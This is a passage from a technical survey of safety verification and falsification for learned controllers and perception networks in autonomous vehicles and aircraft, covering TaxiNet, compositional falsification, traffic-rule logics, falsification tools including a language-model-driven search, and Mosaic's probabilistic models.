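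End-to-end control makes unsafe behavior harder to specify. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position, which a tester can compare with the true position. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies an Audi network that takes camera images and outputs the next point the car should drive to. There may be several safe points, so a tester can't simply mark the output right or wrong. A network that turns pixels directly into steering has no intermediate output to specify.

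Some researchers use another model in place of the missing definition. *CAMUS* uses a simulator, whose settings record what each picture contains, such as a pedestrian that an engineer has placed in the scene. *Generate and Verify* (2020) trains a network to produce pictures from known settings, much as Katz and colleagues did for TaxiNet. Cheng and colleagues train an addition to the Audi network that recognises a chosen property of the input. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses separate trained networks as specifications, and suggests that regulators might one day supply them. Each approach gives a verifier a definition to check against, but the definition of a pedestrian is only as good as the simulator or the extra network, and nobody has a full specification for those either.

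Other researchers write a specification only for the whole system, so they don't have to define what a pedestrian is. Some then look for component errors that make the system fail, some map which component behaviour the system can tolerate, and others calculate requirements for the component from those for the system.

### Searching for the errors that matter

Dreossi and colleagues' method, compositional falsification, needs a specification only for the vehicle. Their main example is an emergency braking system with a radar that reaches 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier to warn of an obstacle. The specification is that the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero. The search proceeds as follows:

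1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right. Simulate the car from many starting speeds and distances, and record which starts are safe.
2. Do the same with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starts that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the other. Only here should the classifier's mistakes matter, so Dreossi and colleagues call this the region of uncertainty.
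4. Test the real classifier by itself on pictures that match this region, and collect the ones it gets wrong.
5. Simulate the complete system with those pictures, and check whether the car collides.

The first three steps involve no pictures, so the search varies only the starting speed, up to 40 mph, and the starting distance, up to 60 metres. For the fourth step, the team generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested AlexNet, an image classifier, on 1,000 of these pictures. It tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and did better when the car was in one of the lanes.

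The last step separated harmful mistakes from harmless ones:

| Start | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m away | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph, 45 m away | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 mph, 56 m away | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 mph, 35 m away | 7.40 | no collision |
| 25 mph, 45 m away | 7.67 | no collision |
| 28 mph, 50 m away | 9.93 | no collision |

The robustness is the car's smallest distance to the obstacle, so −24.60 means that the simulated car went 24.6 metres past it. The pattern would be hard to guess in advance, since the car collided from 40 metres at 25 mph but not from 35 metres at 24 mph.

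The team also checked that the mistakes were causing the collisions. For the start at 27 mph, they moved the obstacle sideways in the picture so that AlexNet would recognise it, and the robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09. Another classifier, Inception-v3, failed on an isolated picture of a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the radar handles such short distances.

In a second experiment, the team trained a network to recognise cows on the road in a driving simulator. It classified 95 per cent of the validation pictures correctly. When the team simulated drives using pictures it got wrong, the car hit the cow in most of them. A network with a high accuracy score can therefore still make dangerous errors.

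The method depends on the link between pictures and physical states. For the desert road, the team set by hand which position in the picture corresponded to which distance in metres. They also varied only three features, so the search could not find a failure caused by rain or by a second car. A classifier that keeps changing its answer might also do worse than one that is always wrong. It might cause a collision that neither imaginary classifier reveals, and step three would then discard the dangerous start.

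*VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, also tests perception in the closed loop against a specification for the whole system. This works for end-to-end controllers too, since the analyst only has to judge the vehicle's behaviour. The shortcut in steps one to three doesn't carry over to these controllers, because a perfect one would be a complete solution to driving, which is harder to imagine than a perfect obstacle classifier.

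### Mapping what the system tolerates

Counterexamples from compositional falsification apply only to the network being tested, so engineers have to repeat the work when they retrain it. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents MLCSHE, a method meant to give a result that remains valid when the network changes. MLCSHE searches for the boundary between network outputs that the rest of the system can handle safely and outputs that lead to a hazard. The search algorithm generates these outputs itself instead of running a real network.

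The team tested its search algorithm on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator. The car had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. The component studied was Pylot's obstacle detector, which draws labelled boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians in each picture. For each simulation, the algorithm chose seven features of the scenario, such as the weather and the shape of the road, and up to two made-up obstacles. Each obstacle needed 11 numbers for its label, the times at which it appears and disappears, and the edges of its first and last boxes, giving 7 + 2 × 11 = 29 values to search over. Between its first and last positions, each box moves in a straight line, because the team found that freely chosen boxes jumped around unrealistically.

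The boundary cannot be a sharp line. CARLA moves its pedestrians at random, and small changes in the input can have large effects on the other networks in the system. Sharifi and colleagues therefore count a region as unsafe if more than a chosen share p of the points in it violate the requirement. They set p at 10 per cent. For each point, the algorithm looks at the nearby points that it has already simulated, and calculates a confidence interval for the share that are unsafe. The point's score is

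score = max(|upper end − p|, |lower end − p|) / max(p, 1 − p)

A low score means that the unsafe share is close to p and that the algorithm has simulated enough nearby points to make this fairly certain. The paper sets p at 5 per cent, so an interval from 5 to 15 per cent scores 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105, and an interval from 40 to 60 per cent scores 0.55 / 0.95 = 0.579.

A standard genetic algorithm would treat all 29 values as one candidate, keep the candidates with the best scores, and combine and alter them to make new ones. MLCSHE instead uses cooperative co-evolution, which splits the search into two smaller ones. It keeps one population of scenarios and another of detector outputs, and evolves them separately. It tries each scenario with several outputs and each output with several scenarios, and scores each by its best pairing.

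The team compared MLCSHE with a standard genetic algorithm and with random search. Each method had about 1,300 simulations per run and ten runs, which took more than 75 days of computing in total. The table gives the average number of boundary points found per run, counting only points that differ from one another by more than a fifth of the maximum possible distance. The second column converts each score limit into the range in which the unsafe share must lie:

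| Score limit | Unsafe share | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.3–12.7% | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5.5–14.5% | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 1–19% | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 0–28% | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

MLCSHE found the most points at every limit except the strictest in the table, where only the genetic algorithm found any. At an even stricter limit of 0.01, none of the three methods found any. MLCSHE has a clear advantage, but its highest counts come from a loose definition of the boundary. At a limit of 0.20, a "boundary" point may lie in a region where almost no runs go wrong or in one where more than a quarter do.

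A hundred points are also very few in a 29-dimensional space, and Sharifi and colleagues had no way to measure how much of the boundary the points cover. They want engineers to use the points to build a monitor that warns when the vehicle is close to a hazard, but they did not build one from these results. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, later develops monitors that forecast violations while the system runs.

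Real detectors may never produce some of the made-up outputs. Sharifi and colleagues reply that a real system will then never reach that part of the space, so including it does no harm. But exploring it uses up simulations, which take about five minutes each. The boundary also depends on the rest of Pylot. Engineers can keep the map if they replace the detector, but they need a new map if they change the planner.

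### Working backwards to the network

Engineers can also derive a perception network's requirements from the system's requirements. In the general scheme Rueß and Burton describe, engineers start with the set of safe states and find every estimate that would lead the controller to keep the system in that set. The network must return one of those estimates whenever the system is in a safe state.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet. They divided the aircraft's position into left, centre and right, and its heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible states and nine possible estimates. The centre band reaches 2.7 metres to either side. Their simplified controller can command the aircraft to turn left, turn right or go straight. The limits are again 8 metres and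 35 degrees.

The first step confirmed that the model was safe when the network's estimates were perfect. The second step let the network return any estimate at any time, and software worked backwards from the unsafe states to find the estimates that led to them. Ruling out those estimates leaves the weakest assumption, the least demanding requirement on the network that still keeps the modelled aircraft safe.

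Suppose the aircraft is on the right and pointing further right. Three of the nine estimates are acceptable:

- right of the centreline, pointing right (the truth)
- right of the centreline, pointing straight
- in the centre, pointing right.

All three estimates make the controller turn left, the only safe command in that state. The network can therefore be wrong about the position or heading, as long as the aircraft still turns left. If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight ahead, six estimates are acceptable, because only a right turn is unsafe.

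These are usable requirements for a perception network, derived without having to define a runway. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses them to help decide what to require of the network. The calculation also works with more detail, taking 82 seconds on a laptop when there were 101 position bands instead of three.

Each derived requirement starts from the aircraft's true state, so proving that the network meets it would mean checking every picture the camera could take in that state, in any weather or light. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible. Engineers can still test the network on labelled pictures, and the paper lists the resulting error rates for one version. If errors in position and heading are independent, as the paper's model assumes, that version would return an acceptable estimate only about 74 per cent of the time when the aircraft is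 on the right and pointing right.

Another option is a monitor that checks the estimates during operation and stops the aircraft if they break the requirement. But the monitor has no access to the true position either, so it has to use stricter rules based only on the sequence of estimates. Such rules don't exist for some systems, but they do for TaxiNet, and the monitored model never became unsafe. However, the probability that the monitor would intervene approached 100 per cent as the run got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

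The method also needs a controller that software can trace backwards. An end-to-end network doesn't have one, so the derivation gives only a list of safe commands for each true state of the vehicle, and there is no way to tell from a picture which state applies. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) proposes a looser approach for complete driving systems. Engineers would use descriptions of what the vehicle must be able to do to break safety measures for the whole system down into performance measures for its parts. Each team would then have a target, but without a calculation like TaxiNet's, a vehicle whose parts all meet their targets could still be unsafe.

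### When the rules are unsettled

The rule for the whole vehicle can also be hard to state when it comes from traffic law. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe traffic rules as fuzzy and poorly defined. They wrote a set of rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic, which expresses the order of events but doesn't measure by how much a rule is satisfied or broken, and tested them on a public dataset. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes similar work on German law and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic.

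A formula needs exact numbers, which the law often doesn't give. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) points out that people interpret the vague wording of traffic laws differently, which makes the laws hard to translate into fixed logical expressions. For example, one engineer might read "safe distance" as the distance a car covers in 1.5 seconds, and another might read it as the distance covered in 2 seconds. At 20 metres per second, these distances are 30 and 40 metres, so a car that follows at 35 metres has a robustness of +5 under the first reading and −5 under the second.

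Exceptions cause a different problem. Suppose a driver must not cross a solid line, but may do so to get round a broken-down lorry if the other lane is clear. If we wrote every exception into the formula, it would grow with each one, and driving allowed by an exception we forgot would count as a violation. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) instead uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions ("deontic") in which one rule can override another ("defeasible"). The ban on crossing the line stays unchanged, and a separate, stronger rule permits crossing when the lane is blocked. This approach still requires someone to define "broken down", for example by setting how long the lorry must have been stationary.

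Rules can also conflict. Suppose a car must leave 1.5 metres when it passes a cyclist and must not cross the solid line, but the lane is half a metre too narrow for both. If the car crosses the line by half a metre, its margins are 0 for the cyclist and −0.5 for the line. If it stays in the lane, they are −0.5 and 0. In STL, the robustness of "and" is the smaller of the two margins, so both choices have a robustness of −0.5, although most people would consider one of them much more dangerous. The car could satisfy both rules by waiting behind the cyclist, but that would break a third rule if the engineer added one against holding up traffic.

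One solution is to rank the rules. If the cyclist's safety ranks first, the car crosses the line. The 2025 survey describes rulebooks, a structured way to settle such conflicts, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) ranks STL rules by priority when planning a vehicle's path. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) aims to find conflicts before anyone drives. It turns each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks, and proposes running several together to see which rules clash.

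Translating a whole highway code by hand would be slow, and researchers are working on more systematic methods. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) converts traffic rules from ordinary language into Prolog, a logic programming language, in four stages. Software can check whether the translated rules contradict one another, but it can't determine whether a legally safe distance is 1.5 seconds or 2. A court could still find that a car satisfying the formula was driven unlawfully.

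## Searching a simulator for failures

Once a specification is written as a formula, a computer can search for runs that violate it. Falsification treats this search as a minimisation problem. It tries to find the simulator input that produces the lowest robustness, and stops as soon as the robustness falls below zero. The method needs only a working simulator, so it also works on controllers whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

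### The search loop

A driver can move a throttle pedal in infinitely many ways during a 50-second drive, so the analyst first reduces the input to a short list of numbers. For the simulated car with the speed limit of 120, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues set the throttle at seven evenly spaced times and the brake at three, and a smooth curve fills in the values between them. Every drive is then a list of ten numbers, and the search repeats four steps:

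1. Choose ten numbers.
2. Turn them into throttle and brake signals and simulate the car for 50 seconds.
3. Calculate the robustness, which here is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.
4. If the result is negative, report the input as a counterexample. Otherwise, use the results so far to choose the next ten numbers.

The search gives up when it reaches a fixed number of simulations, since each one may take minutes.

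The first reduction can strongly affect whether the search finds a failure, because the search can only find inputs that the list of numbers can describe. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly competition between falsification tools, which uses two input formats. Teams choose how to build their signals in the first format, while the second requires signals that are constant between evenly spaced jumps. One specification requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With the first format, purely random search broke this rule in only one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. With the second format and the same car, it broke the rule in every attempt, after about 20 simulations on average.

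### A rough surface

A plot of the robustness against the ten numbers is a surface with kinks, flat areas and many separate dips. The kinks come from the minimum and maximum in the definition of robustness. A small change in the throttle can move the worst moment of a run from 5 seconds to 18 seconds, and the slope of the surface then changes abruptly.

The flat areas come from quantities that take only a few values. A gear is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the robustness of a rule about gears can stay at, say, 0.5 over a large area and give the search no direction to follow. Mixed units also cause difficulty. In a rule about both engine speed and road speed, a margin of several hundred revolutions per minute can hide a margin of 5 in the road speed. ForeSee, one of the competing tools, deals with this by measuring one part of the formula at a time and treating the rest as true or false.

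Most simulators don't provide gradients, so the usual tools use derivative-free methods, which need only the robustness of each run. Nelder-Mead keeps a small group of points and repeatedly replaces the worst. CMA-ES samples points from a distribution and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local minimum. Adaptive stress testing also accounts for how likely each disturbance is.

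### Conventional tools on learned controllers

Engineers developed these tools for conventional controllers, and in 2021 Song and colleagues tested how well the tools worked on learned ones. They tried two methods from each of two established tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, on the conventional and learned controllers for their nine industrial models, including a chemical reactor and a rocket landing. Each method had 30 attempts of up to 300 simulations.

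The table shows how many of the 30 attempts found a violation for two of the systems. The cruise control had to keep its safe distance for 50 seconds, and the fuel controller had to keep an engine's air-to-fuel ratio within 20 per cent of its target. The names in brackets are the training algorithms.

| Controller | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
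| Cruise control, learned (DDPG) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise control, learned (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, learned (SAC) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, learned (DDPG) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, learned (A2C) | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Song and colleagues concluded that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers, but the table supports a slightly different conclusion. Every method missed violations that another method found, but this also happened with the conventional fuel controller. When all four methods find no violations, as with the DDPG fuel controller, the reason may be that the controller is good. On the chemical reactor, the methods found violations in almost every attempt with the conventional controller and never with the three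 learned ones.

The DDPG cruise controller is the most worrying case. Only 2 of the 120 attempts found a violation, so an engineer who made one attempt would almost certainly have missed it.

### Guiding the search by the network's activity

Robustness describes only what the whole system does, so a search can use up its simulations on inputs that make the network behave in much the same way. In *FalsifAI*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also measure how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised. They start from neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as covered once its output has exceeded a threshold. Because a controller runs repeatedly during a drive, they added time to the definition. Some of their eight criteria require a neuron to stay active for a certain period, and others require its output to rise or fall by a set amount within an interval.

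*Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, 2023) describes FalsifAI, which has two search loops. The outer loop looks for inputs that increase coverage, and the inner loop starts from those inputs and minimises robustness in the usual way. The evaluation covered three systems with 18 networks and six specifications, in more than 12,000 runs. On six cruise control models, FalsifAI found violations in clearly more of its 30 attempts than Breach and S-TaLiRo.

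Much of the improvement may have come from spreading the search more widely rather than from looking inside the network. The team also tried a version that spread its tests evenly over the possible inputs and ignored the neurons. FalsifAI did not always beat this version on the cruise control models, although the neuron criteria did better over the full set of tests.

Researchers have also raised more general doubts about neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the approach assumes errors are more likely to appear when tests exercise more of the network. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier study of image networks and confirmed that coverage found fewer defects than following the network's gradients. FalsifAI depends less on that assumption because it uses coverage only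 to choose starting points, and robustness guides the rest of the search.

### Searching a stand-in

Other tools save simulations by learning a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the system, and searching that instead. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, start with a single simulation using a random input. They train a network to predict how fast each quantity in the system changes:

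dx/dt = f_known(x, u, t) + f_learned(x, u, t)

Here x is the state and u is the input. Engineers put the physics they know into the first term, and the network only has to learn the rest. Software then finds an ordinary formula that closely matches the network, and an optimiser calculates the input with the lowest robustness under this formula. Finally, the team tries that input in the real simulator. If it violates the specification, the search ends. Otherwise, the surrogate was wrong about this run, so the team adds the run to the training data and repeats the process.

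An inaccurate surrogate can waste time but can't produce a false counterexample, because each candidate is checked in the real simulator. On benchmarks from the 2024 competition, Kötz and colleagues' method needed orders of magnitude fewer simulations than search methods that don't model the system's dynamics.

Some surrogates are also simple enough for a tool to calculate bounds on everything they might do, which shows where searching is worthwhile. FReaK, the strongest tool in the 2025 competition, fits a linear model, computes the set of states that model can reach and solves for the least robust run. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) searches for flaws in control code that could cause physical harm. Its surrogate for the plant is a neural network designed to allow much tighter bounds than usual, and these bounds made the search up to 98.27 per cent faster. The controller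 in this case is ordinary code, and only the plant model is learned.

A surrogate can also replace the learned controller. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) generates a short program that imitates the network and uses that program to search for failures. The method's success rate on eight systems was 83.5 per cent higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool.

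### A language model as the search method

Numerical methods know nothing about a car until they have simulated it. LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published in September 2026, instead asks a language model to choose each input. The prompt contains:

- the specification as a formula
- the name and range of each input, such as "throttle level at t=0.0s"
- the ten most recent inputs, each with its robustness
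- the outputs those inputs produced, at the same times as the control points
- the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness, and the output at that moment.

The language model returns one new input, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

The speed limit example shows why the critical time is useful. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards is a near miss, with a robustness of +0.42. The prompt then includes the time that determined this value, 20 seconds, when the car was closest to the limit. The throttle was already falling by then, because the third control point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth, at 25 seconds, is zero. Full throttle at all seven points gives −0.21, a counterexample. In practice, the language model usually skipped the near miss. In its readable reasoning, an open-source model identified the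 need for high throttle and low brake straight away.

The team compared LLM-Falsifier with the best tools from the 2025 competition on 21 specifications. They ranked the tools by how many of ten runs found a counterexample, then by the average number of simulations. Using GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 specifications, including two ties. On six, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in every run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call this nearly impossible for a purely numerical method, but FReaK also averaged one simulation on one of the six, which requires that a fighter jet not hit the ground. Random search found counterexamples for another three within about 15 simulations on average, so those were easy to falsify.

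Names and context made a large difference. In a separate test, the team gave a smaller model only numbered inputs and their robustness, without the names, the formula or the outputs. It needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit, and failed to break it in one of ten runs. With the names and formula restored, it needed an average of 1.4 simulations and succeeded in every run.

#### Results on learned controllers

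Only four of the 21 specifications involve a learned controller. Three concern a network that holds a levitating magnet at a chosen position, and the fourth concerns a steam condenser whose pressure a recurrent network controls. The transmission, a line of five cars and the fighter jet use conventional logic. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets:

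| Specification | Random search | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet settles after each change | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| The same, with a wider tolerance | 0 | 10 (30.9) | 0 |
| Magnet follows a set path at the start | 0 | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) |
| Condenser pressure stays in range | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

13 of the 14 first places came from systems without a learned controller. On the first magnet specification, LLM-Falsifier did far worse than random search. To save money, the team limited it to 100 simulations per run, compared with 1,500 for the other tools, but random search needed only about 39.

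A likely reason is that the language model infers cause and effect from names. Anyone who knows what a throttle does can guess how to make a car go too fast, but knowing that an input is a "reference position" does not reveal which sequence of positions will make a particular network fail. The specification for the magnet's path at the start is an exception. The smaller model broke it on its first attempt even when the prompt contained only numbered inputs and their ranges, so names don't explain the result. Perhaps a very simple signal, such as a constant one, is enough to break it, and random search would almost never produce such a signal.

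The 2026 competition included a second tool of this kind, GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5 and was allowed the full 1,500 simulations. In the format with jumping signals, it found violations of the first two magnet specifications in all ten runs, after an average of about 158 and 170 simulations respectively. A language model can therefore find failures in a learned controller when it is allowed more simulations, although two numerical tools needed fewer than 80 on the first specification.

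#### Familiarity with the benchmarks

The language model, GPT-5 mini, may have been trained on material about these systems. The transmission model is more than ten years old, and the competition's reports have been online since 2017. The 2026 report prints hints that come close to giving the answers. Engineers who studied each system wrote them for ATheNA, another competing tool. For the speed limit, the hint is to keep the throttle high and the brake low. That report is too recent to be in GPT-5 mini's training data, but similar advice from elsewhere may be.

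Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not test whether the language model was relying on memory of the benchmark. Their experiment with the names removed can't settle this, because removing the names prevents the language model from both reasoning about throttles and recognising the benchmark. Two results suggest that memory is not the main explanation. The first attempts that worked are mostly ones a driver could guess, and the language model did badly on most of the magnet benchmark, which is just as public. A better test would use an unpublished system, or swap the names of the throttle and brake to see whether the language model follows the names or the results.

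Using fewer simulations also doesn't necessarily make the search faster. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds for each step on the transmission, so the method makes most sense when a single simulation takes several minutes or more.

### Finding and fixing failures in TaxiNet

After finding that TaxiNet met its specification in only 55.2 per cent of runs, Fremont and colleagues looked for the causes and retrained the network. Boeing had given the university team the network without describing its training images, so they did not know in advance where it might be weak.

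The team used the VerifAI toolkit, which varied the aircraft's position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day in a flight simulator and recorded the robustness of each run. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so the team relaxed Boeing's requirement that it stay within 1.5 metres, applying it only after the first ten seconds of each 30-second run. VerifAI supports several search methods, but random sampling was enough here because almost half of the runs failed.

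The team then plotted the robustness against each condition and found three patterns:

- TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- It left the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts the painted lines.
- On clear afternoons its results were erratic, and at 2 pm it did better under dark clouds than in sunshine.

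The third pattern was surprising because the pictures from clear afternoons were bright and sharp. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off, and the erratic results disappeared. Because only the shadows had changed, this is much stronger evidence than the plot that they caused the erratic results.

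They then trained new versions of the network, each with the same number of pictures as the original:

| Training pictures | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra pictures of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The random and evenly spread pictures removed the problems with time of day and clouds, but not the problem at the crossing. The extra pictures helped there, although the aircraft still usually strayed by several metres. They also made the network worse on the rest of the runway.

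Training on failures can also make performance worse. The team further trained the version that scored 82 per cent, adding 20 per cent more pictures. Its score rose to 85 per cent when the added pictures were ordinary ones, stayed at 82 when they came from the conditions where it failed most often, and fell to 73 when they were of the crossing alone.

Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 per cent failure rate is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system". They also simulated the new training pictures and the test runs with much the same range of weather, light and positions on one runway, so the results don't show whether the improvement would hold in snow or at a different airport.

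### When the search finds nothing

A random search that finds no violation supports a limited statistical claim. If n independent random runs all satisfy the specification, we can be 95 per cent confident that the share of violating inputs is below about 3/n. In the competition, ten random searches of up to 1,500 simulations each found no violation of the speed limit. With 15,000 runs, the bound would be about 0.02 per cent.

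Yet a driver can break that limit by holding the throttle down, as drivers in a hurry do. The calculation is correct, but it weights inputs by how often the random search draws them, and a search that picks each throttle value independently almost never picks seven high ones in a row.

A directed search doesn't support even this claim, because it favours some inputs over others. Part-X, a method in the PSY-TaLiRo toolbox, tries to estimate what share of the input space violates the specification by dividing the space into regions and fitting a statistical model to each. On the first-gear rule with free-format signals, Part-X found no violation and gave an upper bound of zero on that share, although random search had found a violation. On a rule about the spacing of the five cars, it also gave an upper bound of zero, even though it had found violations in nine of ten runs. Zero here evidently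 means a share too small for the method to measure.

The outcome also depends on which tools take part. FReaK found a violation of the steam condenser's specification in all ten of its runs in 2025. It did not enter in 2026, and none of the tools that tried the condenser that year found a violation, although the condenser and its network had not changed.

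## Learning a small probabilistic model from simulation runs

A falsification search usually uses little of each run beyond its robustness. Mosaic, the framework from Xie and colleagues, uses recorded runs to build a small probabilistic model of the whole closed loop. Software can then calculate from the model, in about a tenth of a second, how likely the system is to become unsafe in the next few steps. Xie and colleagues use these probabilities to guide a search for failures and to decide, while the system runs, when a conventional controller should take over.

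### From traces to a table of probabilities

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. This is called the Markov property. An MDP with no choice of action is a Markov chain.

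A car's speed and distance vary continuously, so an analyst first has to divide them into cells. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the usual method, which picks a representative point in each cell and computes the chance of moving from there to every other cell. Mosaic counts recorded moves instead, so it needs only a simulator. It builds the model in seven steps:

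1. Simulate the system with 20,000 random input signals, recording its states, the controller's actions and the robustness at each step.
2. Reduce each recorded state to three numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.
3. Cut the range of each number into 10 equal intervals, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells.
4. Round each control action to a whole number.
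5. Count how often each action led from one cell to another, and turn the counts into probabilities.
6. Label a cell unsafe if the lowest robustness recorded in it is below a threshold, and safe otherwise.
7. If the robustness varies too much within a cell, train a classifier to separate its safe states from its unsafe ones, and rebuild the model with the cell split.

The finished models had between 323 and 1,507 cells. The largest, for a cruise controller, went above 1,000 because of the splitting in the last step.

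Steps 2 and 4 discard information regardless of whether it matters for safety. Principal component analysis keeps whatever varies most, so it can lose a quantity that varies little but often determines whether the car stops in time. Rounding turns accelerations of −0.4 and 0.4 into the same action, although one is gentle braking and the other is speeding up.

The probability of moving from cell s to cell s′ under action a is

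ρ(s, a, s′) = (recorded moves from s to s′ under a) / (all recorded moves from s under a)

Suppose a very small cruise control model has three cells, "far", "close" and "unsafe", and the controller always holds its speed when far and brakes when close. The runs might give these counts:

| From | Action | To far | To close | To unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far | hold speed | 450 | 50 | 0 |
| close | brake | 120 | 60 | 20 |

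There are 200 recorded moves from "close", so the probabilities from there are 120/200 = 0.6, 60/200 = 0.3 and 20/200 = 0.1. From "far" they are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

### The question put to the model checker

A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates how likely an MDP or Markov chain is to satisfy a formula. Mosaic uses one called PRISM to check whether the chance of reaching an unsafe cell within the next 10 steps is greater than 0.8.

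The calculation works up from short horizons to long ones. Let uₙ(s) be the chance of reaching an unsafe cell from s within n steps. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. For the other cells u₀(s) = 0, and

uₙ(s) = Σ ρ(s, a, s′) uₙ₋₁(s′)

where the sum covers every possible next cell s′. In the example, the chance from "close" is 0.1 for one step. For two steps it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13, and for ten steps it is about 0.22.

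Mosaic would label this cell "safe" because 0.22 is below 0.8, so a car with more than a one in five chance of losing its safe distance within ten steps would raise no alarm. Real models also have several actions in many cells. Under the standard reading of such a query, the chance has to exceed 0.8 whichever actions the controller takes, which makes an alarm even rarer. A high threshold is reasonable for picking the most promising starting points in a search, but hard to justify for a monitor that protects people.

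### Guiding the search

Mosaic's search for counterexamples alternates between a global stage, which uses the model to choose starting points, and a local stage, which explores around them:

1. Fill a queue with random input signals.
2. Take the first signal in the queue and simulate it. If the robustness is negative, report a counterexample and stop.
3. Find the cell the system was in after five seconds and put the query to the model checker. If the answer is "unsafe", add the signal to the end of the queue.
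4. Use hill climbing, which makes small changes and follows the ones that help, to look for a similar signal with lower robustness. Simulate and check each new signal in the same way.
5. When the budget for local search runs out, go back to the front of the queue.

The algorithm adds new signals to the back of the queue, so the search doesn't stay near the latest promising one. The model only affects which signals the search returns to. It doesn't directly reduce the number of simulations, because the algorithm simulates every signal before consulting the model.

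Xie and colleagues tested the search on nine learned controllers: five for cruise control, two for fuel control and two for a chemical reactor. Cruise control and fuel control each had two specifications, one that the system stay within a limit and one that it recover quickly after leaving it. The reactor had one specification. Pairing each controller with its specifications gave 16 problems, and each method had 30 trials per problem. The comparison included random search, Breach and a variant of Mosaic that refills its queue with random signals instead of using the model checker.

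Mosaic was best or joint best on 13 of the 16 problems. The table shows how many trials found a violation of the "stay within the limit" specifications for cruise and fuel control. The numbered networks were trained to imitate a conventional controller, and the others were trained by reinforcement learning.

| Controller | Random search | Breach | Mosaic without the model check | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
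| Cruise control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 6 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| Cruise control, network 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Cruise control, network 2 | 2 | 4 | 19 | 20 |
| Fuel control, network 1 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 12 |
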